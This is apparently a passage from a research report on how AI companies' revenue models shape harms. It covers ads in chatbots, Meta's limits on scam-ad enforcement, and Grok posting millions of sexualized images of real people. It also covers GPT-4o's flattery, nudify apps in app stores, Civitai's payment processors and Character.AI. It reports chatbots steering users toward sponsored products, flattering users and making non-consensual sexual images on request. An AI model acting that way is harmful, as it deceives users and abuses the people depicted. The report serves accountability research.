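Google sells ads in its AI search products but was slower to put them in its chatbot. It extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025. Fortune reported that Google said in January 2026 it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. Search Engine Land noted that spring that the company had not ruled them out. Google could wait because its search business already earns money when people look for something to buy. Testers can make another useful comparison by putting the same question to these two products from one company.

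Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements that users didn't ask for. The company also mocked ads in chatbots during the Super Bowl. The promise removes the main motive for steering users toward advertisers, and breaking it after so much publicity would embarrass the company.

Anthropic also gives up little revenue by making this promise, because most of its revenue comes from businesses. The promise doesn't seem to cover what other companies build with Claude. A travel site could give Claude an instruction similar to the one in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, where Claude 4.5 Opus was among the most protective models but still recommended the sponsored flight in more than a quarter of trials.

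Meta uses conversations with Meta AI to personalize the ads and posts people see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced the practice in October 2025, with a start date of December 16. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose, and it initially left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

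This arrangement creates different incentives from ChatGPT's. Meta doesn't need users to click on anything during a chat, because it can use what they reveal to target ads later. A chatbot that encourages people to talk about their plans and tastes would improve Meta's ads even if it never mentioned a product. Advertisers' concern for brand safety offers users little protection, since the ad appears hours later beside unrelated content, such as a friend's holiday photos. Users may also never connect the ad to the chat, which makes it harder for them to object.

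### A price on enforcement at Meta

Meta's older advertising business is a rare example of a company deciding how much revenue it would give up to reduce a harm. Jeff Horwitz reported in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show* (Reuters, 2025) that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta took in about $90 billion in that period, so the limit was about $135 million.

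Another internal document put Meta's income from scam ads that carried higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and noted that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. If those ads were still earning as much in 2025, the team could have cut only about 4% of that income before reaching its limit. Meta also banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. It charged higher prices to advertisers it suspected but did not ban, which may have discouraged some scammers but meant that Meta earned more from each ad the rest bought.

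Meta disputes this account. A spokesman said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. If Reuters is right, the case fits the definition of a tolerated harm almost exactly, because Meta knew about the fraud, could have removed more of it, and held back to protect its income. The comparison of income with expected penalties is the decision rule described earlier, applied to actual figures.

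The case involves social media ads, so it can't show how Meta or any other company treats chatbot users. It is more relevant to the ads that chatbots carry. OpenAI let businesses buy ads directly from May 2026, and by August it had tens of thousands of advertisers, too many for its staff to know personally. It reviews most ads with software, sends some to human reviewers and says it suspends advertisers for severe or repeated violations. Comparing OpenAI with Meta would require knowing how certain OpenAI has to be before it bans an advertiser, and whether it has told its reviewers how much revenue they can lose.

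## Subscriptions and paid access to risky features

People who dislike ads in chatbots often recommend subscriptions, reasoning that a company paid by its users has to please them rather than advertisers. This argument holds for steering, because a service without advertisers has nobody to steer users toward. It is less reliable when the risk is that users become dependent on the chatbot. Paying customers also sometimes want a feature that hurts them or other people.

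### What a flat fee rewards

A flat subscription fee gives a chatbot provider a reason to discourage very heavy use. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the provider one cent to answer. The provider makes $17 from a subscriber who sends 300 messages a month but loses $10 on one who sends 3,000. It breaks even at 2,000 messages, or about 67 a day.

The provider still gains from attachment. Suppose the 300-message subscriber would have canceled after six months but stays for two years because she would feel guilty about leaving her chatbot. She brings in another $306, the same as if she had stayed because the chatbot was good at explaining tax forms. The provider would gain most from the 3,000-message subscriber if he cut down without canceling.

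Cheaper computing also makes heavy use less of a problem for the provider. At a third of a cent per message, 3,000 messages cost $10, so the subscriber who was losing the provider $10 now earns it $10. The provider can also sell heavy users a more expensive plan. If someone on a $200 plan sends 3,000 messages at one cent each, the provider keeps $170, ten times what it keeps from the light user. A company with such a plan may welcome heavier use.

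### Subscriptions that people don't use

The most profitable customer in the example sends no messages. Such customers exist in other industries. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied members of three US health clubs. Those with a monthly contract paid more than $70 a month and went about four times, so each visit cost them over $17, although they could have bought a pass for $10 a visit.

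In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney used payment card records to study ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaced a customer's card, the customer had to enter new details to keep the subscription, and cancellations jumped. The economists estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

Neither study covered AI services, but both weaken the argument that people who renew must be satisfied. The direct harm is fairly small, since a forgotten $20-a-month subscription costs $240 a year, while spending on coins has no such limit. The indirect effect may matter more. A subscriber who never thinks about the fee won't cancel over bad advice, so the provider loses less by giving it.

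### What a paywall can do

A company can also charge for one risky feature. This can affect harm in three ways, and each would leave different evidence:

| What the paywall does | How it works | What the evidence would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the feature | The company earns money from people who want it, including abusers | People subscribe and then use the feature to cause harm |
| Deters abuse | Users fear that the company or the police will trace them through their payment details | Abusive requests become a smaller share of what paying users ask for |
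| Reduces volume | Fewer people can use the feature | Total use falls, while the abusive share stays about the same |

A paywall can reduce abuse while githe company a financial reason to tolerate the abuse that remains. Suppose 100,000 people use a free image tool to harass others, and only 5,000 of them subscribe when the company starts charging $20 a month. If those subscribers use the tool as much as before, abuse falls by 95%. But the company now earns $100,000 a month from people who use the tool for harassment, and it would lose that income if it blocked the abuse completely.

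Deterrence also depends on enforcement. A name on a credit card won't discourage someone who expects the company to ignore what they do, or who thinks the request is allowed because the tool keeps fulfilling it.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. X users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. The feature was free within daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

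In late December 2025, many users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

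The Times reporters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked some of the results by hand. The CCDH analyzed a random sample with the help of AI and scaled up the result, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains.

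| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analyzed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The CCDH's total is higher partly because it covers more people and two more days. The CCDH also used a definition broad enough to include anyone in swimwear, while the Times chose a conservative figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualized images that probably showed a child, the basis for its estimate of about 23,000 in total. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly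 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither estimate measures how many of the people pictured had consented. But *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post. Many of the requests therefore probably concerned other people's photos.

On the night of January 8 to 9, X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. TechSpot reports that the restriction blocked free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in X's app, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

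The UK government objected immediately. Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, called the restriction "insulting to victims" and said that X was "monetising abuse". Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that making the tool a premium service was "horrific", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). X, which had subscribers' names and payment details, replied that charging for the tool added protection because the company could hold abusers accountable, according to Gizmodo.

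Kendall objected to X selling the feature, while X defended a different effect of the paywall, its power to deter abuse. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reports that lawmakers and victims called the paywall "not effective".

On January 14, X announced technical limits to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW reports that the limits also applied to subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images through Grok on X in places where the images are illegal. By then, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and the UK regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

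### What the paywall changed

Both counts of sexualized images end at about the time the paywall began, so neither measures its effect. Conger and colleagues say the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and a news report reposted by LexisNexis noted a decline in explicit deepfakes on January 9, but neither gives a figure.

AI Forensics, which has the best data, found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If those users kept making images at the same rate and nobody new subscribed, Grok's output fell by 78%. The CCDH's estimate works out to about 273,000 sexualized images a day, so a 78% fall would still leave around 60,000. The true number could be higher if people subscribed to get the feature, or lower if some existing subscribers became more cautious.

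The content of the images also changed. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in about half of Grok's images from December 25 to January 1, but in fewer than 10% by January 13 and 14. A paywall that only reduced the number of images would have left this share about the same. Subscribers may have been afraid to make such requests under their own names, or X may have added filters before it announced them. AI Forensics thinks some safeguards were responsible. Records of subscribers' requests from those days would show which explanation is right, because deterrence would reduce abusive requests, while filters would increase refusals.

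It is also unclear how much X wanted to sell the feature. A company that cared mainly about selling it would probably have closed the free route through the Grok app. X may have cared more about getting the images off its public feed, where regulators and advertisers could see them. But X sells ads, so it had also benefited from the traffic, including visits from free users. On January 6, its head of product announced that X had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images.

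X's later limits didn't extend to Grok's own app and website. In tests described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and with 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

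ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical requests that the reporters tried, so refusing was clearly possible. ChatGPT and Gemini also have free and paid plans, so a freemium model doesn't by itself lead a company to allow this kind of abuse. xAI had promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots, and its managers may have kept the feature because they believed in that approach, because it attracted users, or both. The abuse fits the definition of a tolerated harm only if xAI kept the feature because of the cost of stopping the abuse.

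Even a complete block on one service would have moved some of the abuse elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the period in 2025 after a large deepfake site shut down and the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images. Posts in a 4chan forum where people request sexual images rose well above the level that a statistical comparison predicted, although the evidence was fairly weak (*p* = 0.10). But Grok probably also led to abuse that would not otherwise have happened, because it was free, easy to use and built into a social network. Without it, people might not have bothered to search for another tool.

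IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that Grok's platform had continued to host explicit images after January. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had made no finding by October and was still investigating whether X had broken its duties on illegal content.

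### When customers want a less safe product

Grok's subscribers wanted a feature that harmed other people, whereas with GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, the subscribers themselves were at risk. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but after users complained, it restored the older model within days for paying users only.

OpenAI had a decent argument for reversing its decision, because removing the model without notice hurt customers who were attached to it. But free users could be just as attached, and OpenAI did not restore their access, so concern about sudden loss can't fully explain the decision. The cost of running another model for hundreds of millions of people may explain the rest, as may the fact that only subscribers could cancel a payment.

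Keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT earned OpenAI very little by the time the company retired it in February 2026. If all of the roughly 100,000 people who, by Fortune's estimate, still chose it each day had paid $20 a month and then canceled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year. That is about 0.05% of the $50 billion in annualized revenue it reached later in 2026. Nobody outside the company knows how many subscribers threatened to leave in August 2025, but the number was probably much larger. The two decisions fit the view that paying customers can keep a risky product available while there are enough of them. But OpenAI had spent those six months developing newer models that its customers might accept instead, so the lost revenue may not have been the deciding factor.

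OpenAI gave up erotica, a product that customers wanted. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how he defended the plan against critics. OpenAI tied access to age rather than payment, but the feature could still have attracted subscribers. Replika had already sold erotic roleplay to subscribers.

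OpenAI delayed the launch, then put it on indefinite hold in late March 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to work on improvements that mattered to more users and still believed in "treating adults like adults". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives other reasons: investors were alarmed by the Grok scandal, staff were worried about safety, and ChatGPT's age-prediction system was wrong more than 10% of the time. If the system were wrong about 10% of minors, it would treat 100,000 of every million minors using ChatGPT as adults.

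Both explanations could be true, since a feature that needs a lot of safety work takes staff away from other projects. As of September 2026, OpenAI had set no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Axios reports that demand for AI erotica is booming, so OpenAI probably gave up some revenue by holding back. This counts against the simple argument that a company sells whatever its customers will pay for. But OpenAI also depends on investors, and one scandal could cost it more in funding than erotica would earn. A small companion app without large investors would have less reason to hold back.

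### Whether free users get less protection

Paid plans usually offer stronger models, but they can also give subscribers access to riskier models and features. After August 2025, ChatGPT's free users got GPT-5, while subscribers could go back to GPT-4o, which was worse at recognizing mental health problems. On X, only subscribers could ask Grok for an image in a public reply after January 9.

Free users are worse off in other ways. They see ads, and in August 2026 OpenAI removed its limit on free text chats, which had been an unintended safeguard against very heavy use.

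An individual subscription doesn't necessarily give users more privacy. Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic could train models on conversations from free and individual paid plans unless the user opted out. They excluded conversations from business plans from training by default.

OpenAI bases its main protections for children on age rather than subscription plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI is giving a teen version of ChatGPT to every user under 18 it can detect. This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. Children who use the free service without logging in are harder to detect.

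There is very little published data on whether free users receive more harmful replies than subscribers do. Safety testers usually report which model they tested but not which plan, even though a chatbot may switch models depending on the user's plan and usage. OpenAI's figure for improvement in ChatGPT's mental health replies doesn't separate free users from paying ones, and the academic audit of ChatGPT's ads measured who saw ads but didn't measure who got bad advice.

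Outsiders could fill this gap with a fairly small study. If 6% of replies on the free plan were harmful and 3% on the paid plan, testers would need about 750 conversations per plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The ad audit included far more conversations, but some of the conversations in this study would need to be long because some harmful patterns develop only over many messages.

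## App stores and payment companies as enforcers

Apple, Google and the companies that process card payments can often make a provider fix a harm that outside testers can only demonstrate, because many consumer AI services need them to reach customers or collect money. But these companies also earn money from the services they police, which gives them a reason to leave a harm in place.

### What an app store earns from AI

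Apple writes the safety rules for the App Store, reviews apps before they go on sale, and can remove any that break the rules. It also takes a commission on what people buy inside apps. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Apple Is Way Behind in AI* (2026), the commission is usually about 30% of a subscription in the first year and 15% after that. On a $20-a-month plan, Apple would get $72 in the first year and $36 in the second. Google plays the same role for Android phones through its Play Store.

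Generative AI apps paid Apple nearly $900 million in fees in 2025, according to an estimate by the analysis firm AppMagic reported in the Journal. About three-quarters of that (roughly $675 million) came from ChatGPT and 5% (roughly $45 million) from Grok. These sums are small for Apple, but it would lose more in fees by removing ChatGPT than by removing almost any other AI app.

Apple also has a financial reason to enforce its rules. Apple (2026) credits consumers' trust for record use of the App Store, which averaged more than 850 million users a week in 2025. The company has long defended its control over iPhone apps by arguing that reviewing them keeps people safe. If courts and lawmakers stopped believing that, Apple could lose far more than its income from AI.

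### The rules for AI apps

Apple's main content rule bars material that is offensive, upsetting or "just plain creepy". This lets Apple reject almost any sexualized image tool but gives developers little idea of what is allowed. Google's more specific rules ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a joke.

Apple has added several rules that affect AI apps. Since November 2025, developers have needed users' permission to share their personal data with another company's AI, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. In June 2026, Apple said it could remove apps with no plan for dealing with content violations, as MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports.

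Apple's October 2026 changes to its App Store rules dealt directly with nudify apps. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, explains that apps must now prevent and remove intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones. Another new rule covers apps that hide a nudify feature until they have passed review. Apple can remove these apps and expel their developers from its developer program.

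Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Apple's rules already prohibited these apps. Sherman campaigns against the apps for the advocacy group UltraViolet Action, but the criticism is fair because Apple's problem had been finding the apps and acting on them.

### Nudify apps in the stores

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a watchdog group, published two studies of nudify apps in the first half of 2026. *Broken Promises* searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list CNBC supplied. *Dangerous by Design* used new accounts to search for seven terms and tested the first ten results for each. The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

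| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps in Apple's store | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Nudify apps in Google's store | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Apple removed afterward | 28 | 15 |
| Apps Google removed afterward | 31 | 7 |

The January total is 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. The download and revenue figures, also from AppMagic, cover everything people did with the apps. Many were general video makers or face-swapping tools, so the figures are a poor measure of how many fake nudes people made or paid for. TTP also counted apps that would only put a woman in a bikini, and some it couldn't test but that advertised templates for undressing people. But it didn't pay for anything and tried only a few searches, so it probably missed many apps.

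The April study also examined how people find these apps. In three of the seven searches on Apple's store, the first result was an ad for a nudify app. Google showed a scrolling row of ads that included some of the most explicit apps in the study. Both stores also suggested searches as testers typed. Apple's suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two. In all, 31 of the apps had age ratings that allowed minors to use them.

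Apple declined to comment to TTP on the April findings. Google said that it investigates reported violations and that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the age ratings in its store. In January, Apple told CNBC that it was also warning other developers to fix their apps or face removal.

In October, TTP tried again with test accounts registered to 13-year-olds and found 135 such apps across the two stores. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026), Apple replied that it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the study and had acted against others that broke its rules. It also said the testers had used old software without Apple's latest parental controls. The old software might explain how a child's account could download the apps, but not how they had passed Apple's review.

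### Whether commissions explain the lapses

The stores' income from nudify apps is probably too small to have made them less vigilant, although TTP suggests that it may have. Even if both stores took 30% of the $117 million that the January apps had ever earned, their combined share would be about $35 million. At the 2025 rate, Apple earns that much from ChatGPT in less than three weeks.

Sherman, citing TTP's October investigation, puts Apple and Google's combined revenue much higher, at $3.9 billion. But that total includes Grok, which people pay for mainly as a general chatbot. It is also hard to reconcile with AppMagic's estimate that Apple earned under $900 million from all generative AI apps in 2025. The $3.9 billion may be what customers paid for the apps, before the stores took their share.

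The cost of enforcement is a more likely explanation. A tool that changes the color of a dress in a photo may also be able to remove it, and a reviewer has to try abusive requests to find out. The developer can also change the app after the review. Checking thousands of photo apps this way would take a lot of staff time. A store that skipped these checks to save money would still be tolerating a harm, even if it didn't care about the commission.

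Apple can't easily blame expense for the ads, because it sells and places the ads in its store and could refuse to sell any on searches for deepfake tools. By April, both companies had also known for months that simple searches turned up nudify apps. They may have been careless, or decided that the problem wasn't worth the effort.

Apple's records could help show how much it relies on outsiders to find nudify apps. In April, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked the company how many people it employs to identify these apps, how many it has found itself, and what it did about them. If Apple had found hundreds that outsiders never noticed, the ones TTP found would look more like ordinary oversights, but if it had found almost none, it would be relying on journalists and campaigners for enforcement.

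### What Apple did about Grok

The Grok case tested whether Apple would act against a much bigger company. On January 9, 2026, after Grok had posted millions of sexualized images on X, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claims that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly (*Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, Senator Ron Wyden's office).

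X and Grok stayed in both stores, and Apple said nothing in public. It explained itself to the senators in a letter dated January 30, which NBC News obtained in April. In the letter, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple said it had found that X and Grok broke its rules and had demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then accepted a new version of X but rejected Grok again, warning that it could remove the app. After further changes, Apple decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

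Apple may have approved Grok too early. In the Reuters tests of January 27 and 28, Grok still fulfilled most of the abusive requests. Unless Apple approved the update in the last two days before its letter, it accepted a product that was still failing badly. However, the iPhone app may have refused requests that Grok's website allowed.

TTP found that by spring, Grok's iPhone and Android apps were blocking attempts to undress women in uploaded photos. NBC still documented dozens of sexualized images over about a month, many showing women in towels or tight costumes, but this was far fewer than in January.

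An app store can also reject one app while the same model remains available through another. Apple's demands didn't reach every developer who used Grok's model. In April, TTP tested a different developer's app that generated images with the model, and it produced a topless picture. The developer said he hadn't known the model could do this, and tightened the settings.

### Whether large apps get lenience

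The senators contrasted Apple's patience with Grok with its quick removal of apps for reporting sightings of immigration agents, such as ICEBlock. Apple defends removing ICEBlock as necessary for safety in AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). The senators said the stores had acted under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. If so, the case is better evidence of government influence than of bias against small developers.

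Small nudify apps are a closer comparison. Apple removed 28 of them in January while giving Grok several chances to improve, though it also warned some small developers first. Removing Grok would have inconvenienced people who used it only for its many lawful purposes, a concern that doesn't apply to apps that exist mainly to make fake nudes.

Apple also had a legal reason to be cautious. Musk's companies had sued it in 2025, alleging that it suppressed apps like Grok in its store, and removing Grok in January would have given them a new complaint. The companies moved to drop the case in September 2026, according to *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* (Bonk, 2026).

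In November 2026, Apple removed the companion app Talkie from its App Store worldwide after reports that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Talkie had 11 million monthly users, so a large audience doesn't guarantee that an app will stay in the store.

Apple earned little from Talkie, however, because most of the app's income came from ads, on which Apple takes no commission. In the first nine months of 2025, Talkie and its Chinese counterpart earned about $7.5 million from subscriptions and in-app purchases. Even if every sale had gone through Apple at the full 30% commission, Apple would have received only about $2.3 million. Grok paid Apple roughly $45 million that year. Talkie's removal is therefore consistent with Apple being more patient with apps that pay it more, although Apple may also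 have considered sexual messages to children too serious to allow a second chance.

Apple also left some high-earning games in its store after researchers showed that the games broke the UK's loot box rules. But a store that does little about most violations will be lenient with large and small developers alike.

TTP's list of 135 apps could support a better test. A researcher could compare how long each app stayed in the store after Apple learned of it with how much commission it paid. The comparison would have to separate apps built for abuse from general tools, because general tools probably earn more and are easier to fix.

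### Whether quiet pressure works better than removal

A defender of Apple could say that the company got what mattered, a less harmful Grok. Removing an app stops new downloads but usually leaves it on the phones of people who already have it, and anyone could still have used Grok on the web. By keeping the app in the store while threatening to remove it, Apple gave xAI a reason to change the product for its existing users.

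MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple the instigator of the changes to Grok. That is hard to establish, because governments, regulators and the press were also pressing xAI in the same weeks. But Apple's repeated rejections probably pushed xAI further than it wanted to go, since xAI would have had little reason to submit weaker fixes first if it had already planned the later ones.

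Some smaller apps improved without being removed. When TTP retested three that had produced nudes in its January study, all three refused, although they would still put a woman in a bikini. Either a warning from a store or the bad publicity could explain the change.

Because Apple acted in secret, other developers couldn't learn what it had required of Grok, and for three months outsiders couldn't check whether the fix was good enough. Apple could have kept its negotiations private and still announced a deadline and published the standard Grok had to meet.

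### Civitai and its card processor

A payment company can cut off a service's income without taking the service offline. It may also be quicker to act than an app store, because it earns a smaller share of each sale. Suppose an image site sells $1 million of credits a month. A card processor that charges 3% earns $30,000, while an app store that charges 30% earns $300,000. If each expects the site to cost it $100,000 a month in legal trouble and bad publicity, the processor would drop the site and the store would keep it.

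The best-documented case is Civitai, where people share AI image models and generate pictures with them. Users pay with an in-app currency called Buzz or buy memberships. The news site 404 Media has repeatedly shown that people used Civitai to make sexual images of other people without their consent.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in spring 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes to try to satisfy its payment processor. It restricted content based on real people less severely, making it harder to find and stopping creators from earning money on it. Civitai therefore banned material that could be entirely fictional but kept models that could imitate an actual woman.

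The processor left anyway, a day earlier than Civitai had announced. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025*, Civitai had told users that they would no longer be able to use cards to buy Buzz or to start or renew a membership. It encouraged them to buy a year's membership before the deadline and promised to accept bank transfers and cryptocurrency within a week.

Within days, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. It attributed the ban partly to new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. But it also told users that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. The laws may have made a ban likely eventually, but Civitai seems to have acted when it did because it had lost card payments.

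By October, Civitai had divided its business between two sites. Civitai (2025) announced that Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content, would take cards and have its own Buzz. The original site still allowed sexual images, but users had to pay for them with a different kind of Buzz. This let the company keep selling sexual content without risking its card income from everything else.

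Tensor.Art, a similar site, came under the same pressure in July 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted AI models that generate pornography or depict celebrities.

Users reuploaded more than 5,000 of Civitai's banned models of real people to Hugging Face, a major site for sharing AI software, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. People who knew how to run a model themselves could still get one. The ban probably did more to stop casual users, who had been able to generate images on Civitai itself.

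These cases complicate the earlier prediction that services selling subscriptions or credits have strong reasons to allow abuse of third parties. Such services need to take payments, which gives card companies power over them. Losing a card processor would have little effect on a free site funded by ads, though the site might lose its advertisers. A revenue model therefore affects who can punish a provider as well as what the provider gains from the abuse.

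### Lawful content that gets removed too

Payment companies can refuse to handle content without showing that it is illegal or harmful. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes how similar pressure reached Itch.io, a store for independent games, and argues that this threatens artistic work. A game about invented characters doesn't misuse a real person's photo. But for a processor that wants to avoid trouble, dropping a whole category takes less work than judging each title.

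The same company can be too strict with some businesses and too lax with others. In 404 Media's *Stripe forbids sex work but profits from non consensual porn*, a spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry, says that the payment company Stripe had banned nearly a quarter of the industry workers and businesses the group surveyed. Meanwhile, Stripe was processing sales for AI platforms that exploited performers' images. The group has an interest in the matter, but there is a simple reason to expect this pattern: a processor can easily see that a business sells pornography, but not whether the woman in an AI-generated picture agreed to it.

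App stores have the same problem with vague rules. Critics objected when Apple used its ban on objectionable content to justify removing ICEBlock and similar apps, according to 9to5Mac. A rule broad enough to cover a new kind of nudify app is also broad enough to cover a lawful app that a government dislikes. Google's more precise ban on undressing apps carries less of this risk, although TTP's results show that a precise rule can still be poorly enforced.

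### When payments move outside the store

Developers can avoid some of Apple's fees by selling subscriptions on their own websites. Apple doesn't let them require this everywhere, and the Journal found that ChatGPT offered no discount to people who subscribed on the web. But a 30% commission gives developers a good reason to sell there, since a company that charged $16 on its website would keep more than the $14 left from a $20 subscription in the app.

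If more customers paid on an app's website, Apple would lose less by removing a popular app. Suppose half of Grok's App Store subscribers moved to its website. Apple's income from Grok would fall from about $45 million a year to $22 million, but Apple could still remove the app. It would then have less reason to be lenient, but it would also earn less from the apps it has to review.

Card companies would become more important if more sales moved from app stores to developers' own websites. When someone pays through the App Store, Apple collects the money and passes on the developer's share, so the developer doesn't need a card processor for that sale. A developer that sells on its own website needs one, and the processor can drop it, as Civitai's did. Customers would also lose some protection, because the purchase approvals that parents set up in an app store don't apply to a website. A child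 with a saved card number could buy a companion app's coins there without a parent's approval.

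## Rival explanations: liability, reputation, competition and company values

Revenue models can't be the whole explanation, because companies with similar models can treat the same harm very differently. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all had ads and premium add-ons when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, but the rate of manipulative farewells ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Grok and ChatGPT both had free and paid plans in January 2026, yet only Grok would generate sexualized images from strangers' photos.

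Four other explanations are legal liability, reputation, competition for users and investors, and the values of a company's leaders. Each makes a prediction that the revenue argument doesn't:

| Explanation | What companies should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Liability | Act after lawsuits, mainly on harms that a court can trace to the product |
| Reputation | Act on harms that attract publicity, even if nobody can sue over them |
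| Competition | Relax safeguards when they are losing users or need investors, however they earn money |
| Leaders' values | Sometimes act before anyone presses them, and accept a loss |

More than one of these explanations can be true. In the decision rule described earlier, the revenue model affects what a company gains from a harmful feature, while liability and reputation affect what it loses. If the revenue argument is right, safety behavior should change when a company starts earning money in a new way.

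### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI's decision to stop minors from chatting freely with its characters is the best-documented case of a consumer AI company giving up users for safety. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. Character.AI announced changes the same day to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The company had probably been working on these changes before the lawsuit, since it could hardly have designed them in a day.

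Legal pressure grew over the next year. In December 2024, a federal complaint in Texas also named Google and Character.AI's founders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). Several states opened investigations after the Setzer lawsuit (Illinois Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*). In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety, and in September the FTC sent its orders.

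On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, linked the decision to lawsuits and regulatory pressure.

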